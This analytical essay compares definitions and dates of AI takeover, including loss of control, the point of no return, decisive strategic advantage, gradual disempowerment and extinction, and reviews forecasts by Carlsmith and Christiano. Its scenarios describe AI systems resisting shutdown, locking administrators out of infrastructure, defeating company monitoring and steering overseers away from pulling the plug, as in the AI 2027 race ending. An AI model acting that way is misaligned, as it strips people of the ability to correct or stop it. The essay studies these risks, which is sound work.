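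Stix and colleagues tried to measure those degrees. They searched 130 works on the dangers of AI for scenarios that explained in detail how events led to an outcome. They kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions, including the EU Code's and the 2025 safety report's. They then dropped those too vague for them to estimate an economic cost, which left 12.

They wanted to score each scenario for severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people the event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting any harm already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

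They used economic cost to measure both, on a scale that runs from 0 for a loss of $1 to 100 for a loss of $550 trillion, their figure for human extinction:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

The logarithms compress large differences in cost. A disaster costing $30 billion, the cheapest of the twelve, scores about 71. A disaster costing $275 trillion, half as much as extinction, scores 98.

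The scale has three regions:

- **Deviation** covers harm that is limited and easy to contain, below a cost of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. The unauthorised purchase belongs here, and so does the deleted database described earlier.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow.
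- **Strict loss of control** covers harm of the greatest severity that nobody can ever stop, such as human extinction.

Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict ones ended in extinction. None of the twelve was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that experts do not use "loss of control" for minor incidents. This inference is weak, because people who write detailed scenarios about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to describe a minor mistake. Stix and colleagues may still be right about usage, since a term that covers both an unwanted purchase and human extinction is not much use in an emergency plan.

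A bigger problem is that the scores don't separate severity from persistence. Persistence was hard to price, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, and each scenario's two scores are identical. The results therefore can't distinguish a terrible but brief event from a mild but irreversible one. People worried about losing the ability to correct course care most about irreversible events, even if they seem mild at first.

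Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of the taxonomy, explaining that its uncertain nature did not suit their method. They leave the question of how to quantify it, in cases where people survive, for future research. One difficulty is that a scale based on economic cost cannot detect disempowerment if people become richer at the same time. If AI systems permanently took every important decision away from people while making the world economy ten times larger, the change would count as an enormous benefit on that scale. Yet humanity would have absolutely lost control of its future, which is the point that strict loss of control is meant to mark.

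### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe an earlier threshold, a "state of vulnerability". Society reaches it when an advanced AI system has enough ability, resources and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control, or could get them without further human help. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong, and they compare it to a bomb that is ready to explode but that nobody has lit.

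People could create this state by giving AI systems more permissions in power grids, armies or research laboratories, perhaps to keep up with competitors. An AI system could also create it by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody meant it to have. A malfunction, whether misalignment or an ordinary fault, could then trigger the loss of control. Some early language models, for example, had a fault that made them answer questions about a rare string of characters by explaining the unrelated word "distribute".

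The state of vulnerability resembles a decisive strategic advantage in that both describe what an AI could do, not what it has done, but it is much easier to reach. A system able to cause a few billion dollars of damage that was hard to stop could put society in this state even if it could not defeat an army. People may be able to leave the state by revoking the AI's permissions, in which case they have not yet lost the ability to correct course. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI systems only the access they need for a task, partly to avoid reaching this state.

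They argue that a society that stays vulnerable will almost certainly lose control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never happen. Whether that conclusion holds depends on whether the danger falls over time. If the chance of a serious malfunction is 2% every year, the chance of at least one within fifty years is 64%. But if the chance starts at 2% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total chance stays below 4%, however long people wait. Their argument is a good reason to doubt promises of complete safety, but it does not show that society will almost certainly lose control.

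Stix and colleagues also describe a "suspended" loss of control, which has not yet happened but is bound to. They advise keeping it suspended forever, which would be possible only if it were not bound to happen. People living through this period could not tell whether the loss was still avoidable. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because the moment when people lost control may be hard to identify.

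### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any such moment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that killed or impoverished its members would not last long.

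AI could remove this need. If AI systems can do a job better or more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to use them, and those that refuse will fall behind. People could lose influence this way without anyone wanting them to. For example, a bank might replace its loan officers simply because a competitor has.

Once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated weapons can ignore its citizens. Culture might change too, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Ideas that harm people could spread further, because adopting them would no longer make a society less productive.

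Losing influence over the economy, politics or culture would make it harder to regain influence over the others. Companies that had grown rich through automation could pay lobbyists to oppose limits on it. New laws could give AI systems more authority, and popular films and books could make this seem fair and inevitable. People who tried to repair the economy through politics would find they had lost political influence too.

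At the end of this process, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in the paper's words as quoted by Chin and colleagues. The loss could be relative, with people controlling a shrinking share of the world's growing resources, or absolute, with people unable to secure even what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, deceive anyone or disobey an order, although any of these would make matters worse.

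### Would all humans lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is not convinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people will still own property after they stop earning wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments can tax whatever is left. He thinks people would also keep their cultural influence, because they would have the money to choose what AI systems produce for them.

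He does expect power to become concentrated. Only a small share of people own much capital, and a government that no longer needs its citizens might listen only to the rich. But he doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power too. If they had solved how to align AI, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to stop. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

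Kulveit replied in the comments that the people formally in charge of an institution often do not control it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which he traces back to thirteenth-century customs collectors. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much it takes or where the money goes. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with the politicians at its head merely approving the systems' decisions. If the systems obeyed a president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which he thinks officials and citizens would resist.

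Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England was executed after a civil war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later British kings gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to other kings, including Louis XVI of France. The commenter thought the closest parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering without a fight, which is much more like an ordinary takeover. This is a fair objection to using the monarchy as an example of gradual decline. But Kulveit's narrower point still holds, because kings' titles did not preserve their power, however they lost it.

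Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and handled conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees it would not happen if "aligned" meant that the systems carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Even under the first, weaker meaning, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so the two also disagree about how institutions would behave.

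One of Kulveit's co-authors added that powerful people might see the danger and accept it anyway. A leader might take a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and let his AI do as it pleased afterward. Others might have to accept similar deals to keep up with him. Davidson built a version of the argument that he found more persuasive than he expected. In it, hundreds of officials and executives fail to cooperate, partly because none expects to die and they prefer AI systems that flatter them. The AI systems don't seek power, but they divert more than 99% of what they produce to purposes that people don't value.

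### Can people deal with the problems as they appear?

Davidson also thinks that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because the process would happen in the open over many years. People would understand it better once it had begun, could use AI to help them respond, and would have a strong reason to act if everyone was losing power. A takeover by power-seeking AI, by contrast, might become obvious only when it was too late to respond, and the AI would resist.

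His argument works only if people keep their means of responding while they wait for better evidence. Suppose a general strike can force a government to change its policy only while people do at least half of the country's essential work. Suppose also that people still do 80% of that work when the problem becomes obvious, and that they need five years to organise a strike. If AI takes over 4 percentage points of the work each year, people will still do 60% of it when the strike begins, which is enough to force a change. At 8 points a year they will do only 40%, and the government can ignore them.

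Besides strikes, people can use votes, lawsuits and property, but each depends on institutions that might also be changing. A court order is useful only if someone carries it out, and property only if the state protects it. One commenter noted that a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments and government payments, they would all be in the pensioner's position.

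It therefore matters whether public opinion changes before the ability to act on it does. Davidson may be right that people will understand the problem better in ten years. That is a good reason to delay choosing detailed remedies, but a much weaker reason to delay protecting the means of applying them, for example by keeping enough trained people to run essential services without AI.

### Handing over control on purpose

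Davidson's other main reply is that handing decisions to AI might be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He thinks refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. Letting it make decisions might even increase people's effective control, just as a patient is more likely to get what she wants if she leaves an operation to a good surgeon.

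Chin and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with a different argument. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so they distinguish control over AI from control over the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They argue that humanity might keep control over those things without directly controlling AI. Humanity could also control AI without controlling those things, just as a farmer with complete control of his fields will still go hungry if he can't cook.

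They list four requirements for being in control:

- being able to set goals and change them later
- being able to observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene
- having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- having parts whose goals fit the goals of the whole

Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply, and no one in the town could operate the valves. If residents vote to give farms priority over swimming pools, they are in control of what matters to them if the water then goes to the farms, but not if nothing changes, even if the water is clean and cheap. The best test is to ask for a change that the system would not have made by itself.

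The same test applies to a handover by the whole world. Suppose every government freely gives an aligned AI system authority over its army and economy, with no way to take it back. People can still correct course if the system carries out whatever changes they later agree on, but not if it keeps pursuing only what they wanted at the time of the handover, however well it treats them. Even in that second case, the handover would not be an AI takeover, because people chose it. Anyone who defines the endpoint of a takeover as the loss of the ability to correct course therefore has to add that the loss happened against human wishes.

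Governments may still be tempted to hand over power permanently. Davidson notes that countries might be able to make binding promises to one another only by giving AI full military power. A promise is worth less to other countries if the government that made it can cancel it, so governments have a reason to give up the power they would need to fix a mistake.

### When the conquered can no longer organise

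The historians' test closest to this endpoint is the moment when a conquered people can no longer organise a joint response. Chin and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a group loses control because its members cannot come together to choose goals. The peoples of the Andes, divided by old enmities and weakened by epidemics, were in that position for much of the sixteenth century.

But they had never been united, and neither has humanity. Even so, humanity can evidently correct some mistakes. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did so, though humanity has done much less well with climate change. So the argument that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it, which Chin and colleagues attribute to some critics, goes too far when applied to humanity's control of its own course. Humanity could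 also lose the ability to correct one kind of problem and keep it for another, so there may be no single date on which it loses the ability altogether.

The historians' test also leaves out whether a joint response could work. The Indian rebels of 1857 organised one and lost. People under AI rule might likewise hold meetings, elect leaders and agree on a plan, but have no means of carrying it out. By the historians' test, their conquest would be incomplete even though they could no longer correct course.

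Bengal resembles gradual disempowerment more closely, because the nawabs kept their formal authority after they had lost real power. But the East India Company gained its position by winning battles, which gradual disempowerment does not require.

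## In what order would these endpoints be reached?

Gradual disempowerment could end human control without any AI system becoming unbeatable. The idle system of 2043 is unbeatable but has taken no control from anyone, so neither endpoint has to come first. The order of two endpoints is fixed only if reaching one implies that the other has been reached, which can be worked out logically before anyone makes a forecast.

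### Which endpoints imply which

Extinction belongs on the list too, because many takeover stories end with it. The main text of the 2026 safety report gives a usable test for "loss of control", which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

A decisive strategic advantage does not imply any of the other endpoints. Suppose an AI system has this advantage because it could defeat every possible alliance, but it does whatever its operators ask and lets them change its objectives or switch it off. Nobody has lost control of it, people still govern, everyone is alive, and researchers can still reduce the danger by improving its objectives.

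The point of no return doesn't imply any of them either. In Kokotajlo's example of the boxed AI, that point has already passed, although the developers can still delete their system and people still run every government.

Loss of control is also independent of the other endpoints. Carlsmith gives the example of a misaligned system that people could remove only by shutting down the internet. Regaining control would be extremely costly, so this case meets the definition. But the system might be unable to defeat a police force, and governments might still have time to stop companies from building something worse.

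Permanent disempowerment implies that the point of no return has passed, because people with no influence can't reduce the risk. The exception is a permanent handover that people chose and that turns out to be safe, since there may then be little risk left to reduce. Permanent disempowerment doesn't imply extinction, because people might live comfortably without deciding anything. It also doesn't imply a decisive strategic advantage, because many AI systems might run the world together while none could defeat the rest. It implies loss of control only if that term includes "passive" loss, through dependence on obedient AI systems.

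Extinction implies that the point of no return has passed, since nobody is left to reduce any risk. It also implies permanent disempowerment, except in Bales's odd case in which machines carry out a plan that humans left behind. But extinction doesn't require an AI system capable of conquering the world, because a war between human governments could kill everyone even if all the AI weapons on both sides obeyed orders.

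| If this has happened | Must an AI be unbeatable? | Must it be too late to prevent a takeover? | Must people have lost control of AI? | Must humanity be permanently disempowered? | Must humanity be extinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | – | No | No | No | No |
| Point of no return | No | – | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | – | No | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | No | Yes, unless people chose it and it is safe | Only if passive loss counts | – | No |
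| Extinction | No | Yes | No | Almost always | – |

Only three of the five endpoints come close to forming a sequence in which reaching one implies having reached the earlier ones. The point of no return can't come after permanent disempowerment, and neither normally comes after extinction. A decisive strategic advantage and a loss of control can come before, between or after these three, or never. The endpoints are better thought of as overlapping sets of possible worlds, with some worlds in all five sets and others in only one.

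The historians' tests are not always met in the same order either. In Peru, the capital fell before the last realistic attempt to expel the Spaniards, whereas in Mexico, the Aztecs arguably had their last realistic chance the year before their capital fell.

### Dating the "race" ending of *AI 2027*

Logic leaves the order mostly open, so the order depends on how events unfold. One of the most detailed published stories of a takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by December, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

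AI 2027 has two endings from that point. In the "slowdown" ending, the company changes course and humans stay in charge. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. The race ending doesn't label most of the endpoints and often gives only a season or a year, so dating them takes some interpretation.

The **point of no return** comes in December 2027, which the scenario calls "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, Eli Lifland puts it in late 2027 or at the end of that year.

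There is a good case for October. Kokotajlo's definition refers to people trying to reduce AI risk, and after the committee's vote the worried researchers can only hope that they were wrong or that the company's quick fixes worked. The date could also be earlier. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried for some time to write a good ending for a world in which a two- or three-month pause was not enough to solve alignment, but struggled to come up with anything realistic. If alignment is that hard, the last real chance may have passed before the committee met.

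Someone could also argue for a later date, because AI 2027 says that in December humans could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried. By then, though, Agent-5 is making sure that the committee sees no reason to try. Whether that option still counts depends on what "realistic" means.

**Loss of control** is reached in June 2028. By then Agent-5 has complete control over OpenBrain's computers, the company's monitoring has stopped working, and officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. Regaining control would be extremely costly, if not impossible. Under the EU Code's looser wording, people lose control in September 2027, because the company can no longer reliably direct Agent-4, even though it can still shut it down. The engineer from the invented case, who wanted to see a shutdown order fail before giving a date, could never give one, because nobody in the race ending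 orders a shutdown.

**Decisive strategic advantage (June 2029).** The American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a single new system, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 "has no rival", and everyone knows it could overpower humanity. June is a guess, since the story dates the deal only to 2029 and then moves on to late 2029.

A reader could choose 2028 instead, because by then the two countries' systems have agreed to support each other against humans. If the systems count as one party, they may already have been unbeatable. December 2027 is harder to defend. AI 2027 suggests that Agent-5 could plausibly have launched a coup that month, but Agent-5 judged the attempt too risky because people might still have switched it off.

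**Permanent disempowerment** comes in October 2029. By late 2029 the leaders and managers who still go to work are mostly pretending to do their jobs, and AI has captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist. Earlier, humans had at least approved the big decisions, including the one to let AI into the armed forces. But a reader who takes the remark about December 2027 literally could date permanent disempowerment to January 2028, since people with no plausible chance of controlling their future have arguably lost their influence for good. Their chance of avoiding permanent loss (Q) was already close to zero by then, while their current influence (H) fell more slowly.

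**Extinction** comes in June 2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone and its machines then kill the survivors. Consensus-1 stores scans of human brains for study or possible revival, so someone who thinks a stored copy could be a surviving person might say humanity is not quite extinct.

The scenario makes this step seem much more certain than its writers thought it was. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very little of such a system's resources, and it might care about them slightly. So even if everything up to 2029 happened as written, Lifland would not expect extinction to follow. If "takeover" meant extinction, then by his estimate AI would never take over in most such worlds.

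The scenario uses "Takeover" as its heading for 2030. Kokotajlo himself argued in 2020 that the date of AI takeover is the point of no return. By that definition, the takeover happened about two and a half years earlier, while the public was enjoying a booming economy and friendlier politics. Lifland attributes the delay to the AI being in no hurry. It spends 2028 and 2029 building factories and robots until it is extremely confident that it can survive without people. He admitted that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing, so the gap between the early and late endpoints is one of the less reliable parts of the story.

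### How the authors have revised their dates

*AI 2027* presented 2027 as the most likely single year for AI that could do all human cognitive work, not as a firm prediction. Its authors' medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration of AI research had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared.

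Their forecasts later moved back and then forward again. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

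In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In its latest update, in August 2026, AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90% and reported slightly shorter timelines. It calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project page, Kokotajlo's new median for AI that is at least as good as top experts at nearly every cognitive task is November 2028, roughly a year later than in the scenario. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would push the dates back.

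If the whole race ending ran at 75% speed from April 2025, the point of no return would move from December 2027 to about November 2028, and extinction from June 2030 to about March 2032. The time between them would grow from 30 months to 40, but the endpoints would still be close together and in the same order.

A slower takeoff would put much more time between the endpoints. In the scenario, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland's median for a similar step, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, is two years, but he told AXRP that his 80th percentile is ten years or a bit more.

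### A slow case

In a hypothetical case, people in 2030 do 90% of the world's essential work, such as growing food, running power stations and policing the streets. AI systems take over one percentage point of it each year. The systems are reliable and popular, and none of them ever seizes anything.

As in the earlier example of a general strike, people can force governments and companies to change course only while they do at least half of the essential work. Their share falls to half in 2070. Changing the economy so that institutions still need people would take 18 years of training, lawmaking and rebuilding, so the changes have to begin by 2052. Governments hold a conference on the subject that year, which most people have never heard of, but they only agree to meet again in five years. Because they don't begin the changes in time, the point of no return is 2052, when people still do 68%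 of the essential work.

After 2070, voters who object to what the AI systems are doing can no longer make anyone listen. They could still switch the systems off, but this would cause a famine because the systems now produce and deliver much of the world's food. People have lost control by the safety report's definition, if passive loss counts. In 2095 people do a quarter of the work, and the last engineers who could run a power grid without AI retire. After that, nobody has a realistic way to restore human influence, though parliaments still meet and people are rich and healthy.

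In this case, no AI system ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, because there are thousands of systems and none could defeat the others. Humanity doesn't become extinct either.

| Endpoint | Race ending of *AI 2027* | Other dates a reader could defend | Invented slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | December 2027 | October 2027 or earlier | 2052 |
| Loss of control | June 2028 | September 2027 | 2070 |
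| Decisive strategic advantage | June 2029 | 2028 | Never |
| Permanent disempowerment | October 2029 | January 2028 | 2095 |
| Extinction | June 2030 | Never, if stored copies count as survival | Never |

Permanent disempowerment comes 22 months after the point of no return in the race ending. In the slow case, it comes 43 years after the failed conference that marks the point of no return.

The endpoints in the race ending are so close together that readers can disagree about their order. A reader who uses the EU Code's wording will put the loss of control before the point of no return, and one who treats the two countries' AI systems as a single party may put the decisive strategic advantage a year earlier. These disagreements make little difference for most purposes. Two people who had bet on whether AI would take over by the end of 2035 would agree on who had won, whichever of the five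 endpoints they had in mind, unless one of them counted stored copies as survivors.

The choice of definition matters most when change is slow, because people may spend decades in a world that has reached some endpoints and not others. In the slow case, people who bet on whether AI would take over by a given date between 2052 and 2095 could disagree about who won. In 2095, someone who defines takeover as a decisive strategic advantage or extinction would say that AI had never taken over, while someone who defines it as the point of no return would say that it had done so two generations earlier.

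Lifland considers slower takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people can do something about them later. In the slow case, they could do so until 2052. That deadline comes 18 years before people lose the power to force a change and 43 years before the loss becomes permanent, so anyone waiting for either of those endpoints would miss it.

Slow and fast change could also combine. Suppose that in 2075 one AI system in the slow case became unbeatable and seized every government. Permanent disempowerment might then come 20 years sooner, and the slow case would include a decisive strategic advantage, which it otherwise lacks. The point of no return would still be 2052 if the failed conference had also been the last realistic chance to prevent the seizure. If governments could have prevented the seizure until 2074 by limiting how powerful any single system became, there would be two points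 of no return, 2052 for the slow loss of influence and 2074 for the seizure.

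## How much does the endpoint change one forecaster's probability?

The order of the endpoints limits the probabilities a consistent forecaster can give them. For example, permanent disempowerment through a takeover can't come before the point of no return, so it can't be the more likely of the two to have happened by any given date.

### Narrower outcomes and later dates

A narrower outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Every future in which AI takes over and kills everyone is also a future in which AI takes over. If A is the narrower outcome and B the broader one,

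P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a takeover and that half of all takeovers would kill everyone. She should then put the chance of extinction through takeover at 10%. She may still put the chance of extinction from all causes at 25%, because an asteroid or an engineered plague could kill everyone without a takeover.

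A later endpoint is also less likely to be reached by a fixed date, because some futures will have reached the earlier endpoint by then but not yet the later one.

Both effects appear in another invented forecast. The forecaster sees a 30% chance that the world will pass the point of no return by 2035. She expects 80% of those cases to end in permanent disempowerment and the rest to turn out well by luck. In half of the cases that end in disempowerment, she expects it to happen after 2035.

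- Disempowerment eventually: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%
- Disempowerment by 2035: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 12%

If someone asks her how likely an AI takeover is by 2035, she can honestly answer 30% or 12%. The narrower outcome lowers her probability from 30% to 24%, and the deadline then halves that to 12%.

The 24% covers only futures that pass the point of no return by 2035. If a further 15% pass it later, and 80% of those also end in disempowerment, her total probability of eventual disempowerment is 36%. That is higher than her 30% for the point of no return, but the two are consistent because only the 30% has a deadline.

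Neither rule applies to endpoints that don't contain or follow one another, so two forecasters can rank them differently and both be consistent. One might give a decisive strategic advantage 25% and permanent disempowerment 10%, because she expects unbeatable systems to stay obedient. Another might give them 5% and 20%, because he expects people to lose influence gradually to many systems.

### Carlsmith's six steps

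Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows how much the first rule can matter. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he split his argument into six steps, all of which had to come true by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the probabilities up to any step gives the chance of getting that far.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
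|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
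| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 13.5% is the probability that misaligned systems will do enormous damage, whether or not people then stop them. The 5.4% is the probability that people won't stop them and will lose power for good. The 5.1% is the probability that this loss will also destroy humanity's long-term potential. The 13.5% at the fourth step is more than two and a half times Carlsmith's total of 5.1%.

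The last step hardly changes the figure, because Carlsmith thought unintended disempowerment was almost certain to be a catastrophe. A reader who accepted his first five steps but thought AI rule had an even chance of going well would put existential catastrophe at 2.7%, half the probability of disempowerment.

All three figures cover only one route to the outcome. The third step would be false if aligned systems were easy to build, but a careless company could still build a misaligned one that did a trillion dollars of damage. The 13.5% leaves out such cases, so it is lower than the total chance of that much damage from AI. The deadline leaves out other cases. If people passed the point of no return in 2068 but kept governing until 2072, their disempowerment would come too late to count towards the 5.4%.

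Carlsmith described his total as highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show how far apart his probabilities for the different endpoints had become. Even if he had become certain of the first step, that people could build such systems, the total would have risen only to 7.9%. A change to the third or fifth step alone could explain the rise, but that step would have to go from 40% to about 78%. The chance of a trillion dollars of damage would have risen from 13.5% to about 26% if he had become that much more pessimistic about alignment, the third step, but would not have changed if he had become more pessimistic about stopping the systems once they caused damage, the fifth. He may well have changed his estimates for several steps.

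### Christiano's figures from 2023

In 2023 Paul Christiano published estimates for several endpoints, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists and charts. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future in the same ten years. By "powerful" he meant able to make human labour obsolete.

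His takeover figure includes 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build. The other 7% is for futures in which those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows some day. Of the 20% for mass death, 11% is for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid change.

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Adding the full 20% for most people dying would double-count the futures in which a takeover kills most people, because the 22% already includes them. His figures divide the future roughly as follows.

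| Future | Probability | AI takeover? | Most humans die? | Future irreversibly damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans live | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| People ruin the future in some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
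| **Total for each outcome** | 100% | 22% | 20% | 46% |

In half of the takeovers Christiano imagined, most people would still be alive ten years after powerful AI arrived. Some of them might die later, so the table understates how deadly takeovers could be in the long run. Christiano also counts every takeover as irreversible damage in his sum. Carlsmith gave a 5% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be a catastrophe, and Greaves's point about worthy successors would allow a higher chance.

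The list also describes the 9% in two ways, first as the probability of futures in which "most humans die" and then, in the sum that leads to 46%, as "additional extinction probability". A war that killed 60% of humanity would fit the first description but not the second.

In 2023, Christiano's probability of disaster ranged from 11% to 46%, depending on which outcome counted as disaster. He warned that the figures were rough and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. The choice of endpoint could therefore change his answer by a factor of about four, compared with about two for this day-to-day variation.

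None of these figures has a calendar deadline. The ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI, so a forecaster who expected it in 2045 would be forecasting the decade to 2055. To compare the 20% with an estimate for 2035, a reader also has to know when Christiano expected powerful AI.

### What Christiano meant by takeover in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation two months earlier. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the sentence but not the definition Christiano gave immediately afterwards. Wells (2026) quotes that definition at length in *Driverless*. Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. He said anyone who wanted to stop them, including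 Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

This definition requires AI systems both to decide what happens and to be impossible for anyone to stop. In the hypothetical case from the start of the report, it would date the takeover to 2051, when the system takes command of the world's governments. An unbeatable system that takes no action wouldn't meet the definition, nor would missing the last chance to prevent a takeover, because AI wouldn't yet be deciding what happens. The closest of the usual endpoints is permanent disempowerment. Christiano called a takeover "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", though he didn't say that it must be permanent.

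The military comparison leaves unclear whether the definition covers AI systems that no single person could stop but that governments could stop together. An ordinary citizen can't stop the US military, but Congress could by refusing to fund it. Taken literally, the definition might cover such AI systems, but Christiano's remark about the end of human sovereignty suggests that he meant something stronger.

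The definition doesn't require anyone to die. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and regarded a takeover as terrible even if they didn't. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. This could be true even if the probability of such an accident were below half. If heart disease would otherwise kill 25% of the audience, an AI accident would become the more likely cause of death at slightly more than 20%, because it would also kill many of the people who would have died of heart disease.

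Christiano found it hard to say how high a "high risk" was. He put it at "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as possible, and said it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. In 2023 he had put the chance at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, but that estimate had no three-year limit.

In September he had put the chance that humans would catastrophically lose control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, taking everything into account, according to *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026). The two extra years nearly quadruple the probability, about as large a change as between the narrowest and broadest outcomes on his 2023 list. A steady risk of 4% a year would produce only 11.5% over three years, so to reach 15%, the risk has to rise to almost 6% a year in the second and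 third years.

Christiano's three-year estimates of 15% in September and 50% in November aren't directly comparable, because the 15% allowed for people slowing down and the 50% assumed that they wouldn't. A fairer comparison uses his interview a week after the first lecture (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel asked about the risk of AIs "taking over or disempowering humanity" in the next 6–12 months, and Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

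Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, made Christiano's answer more exact than it was. In ratio terms, even September's 4% is "more like" 10% than 1%, because it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Christiano had probably become more worried, since Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, but his answer doesn't establish that his estimate had more than doubled.

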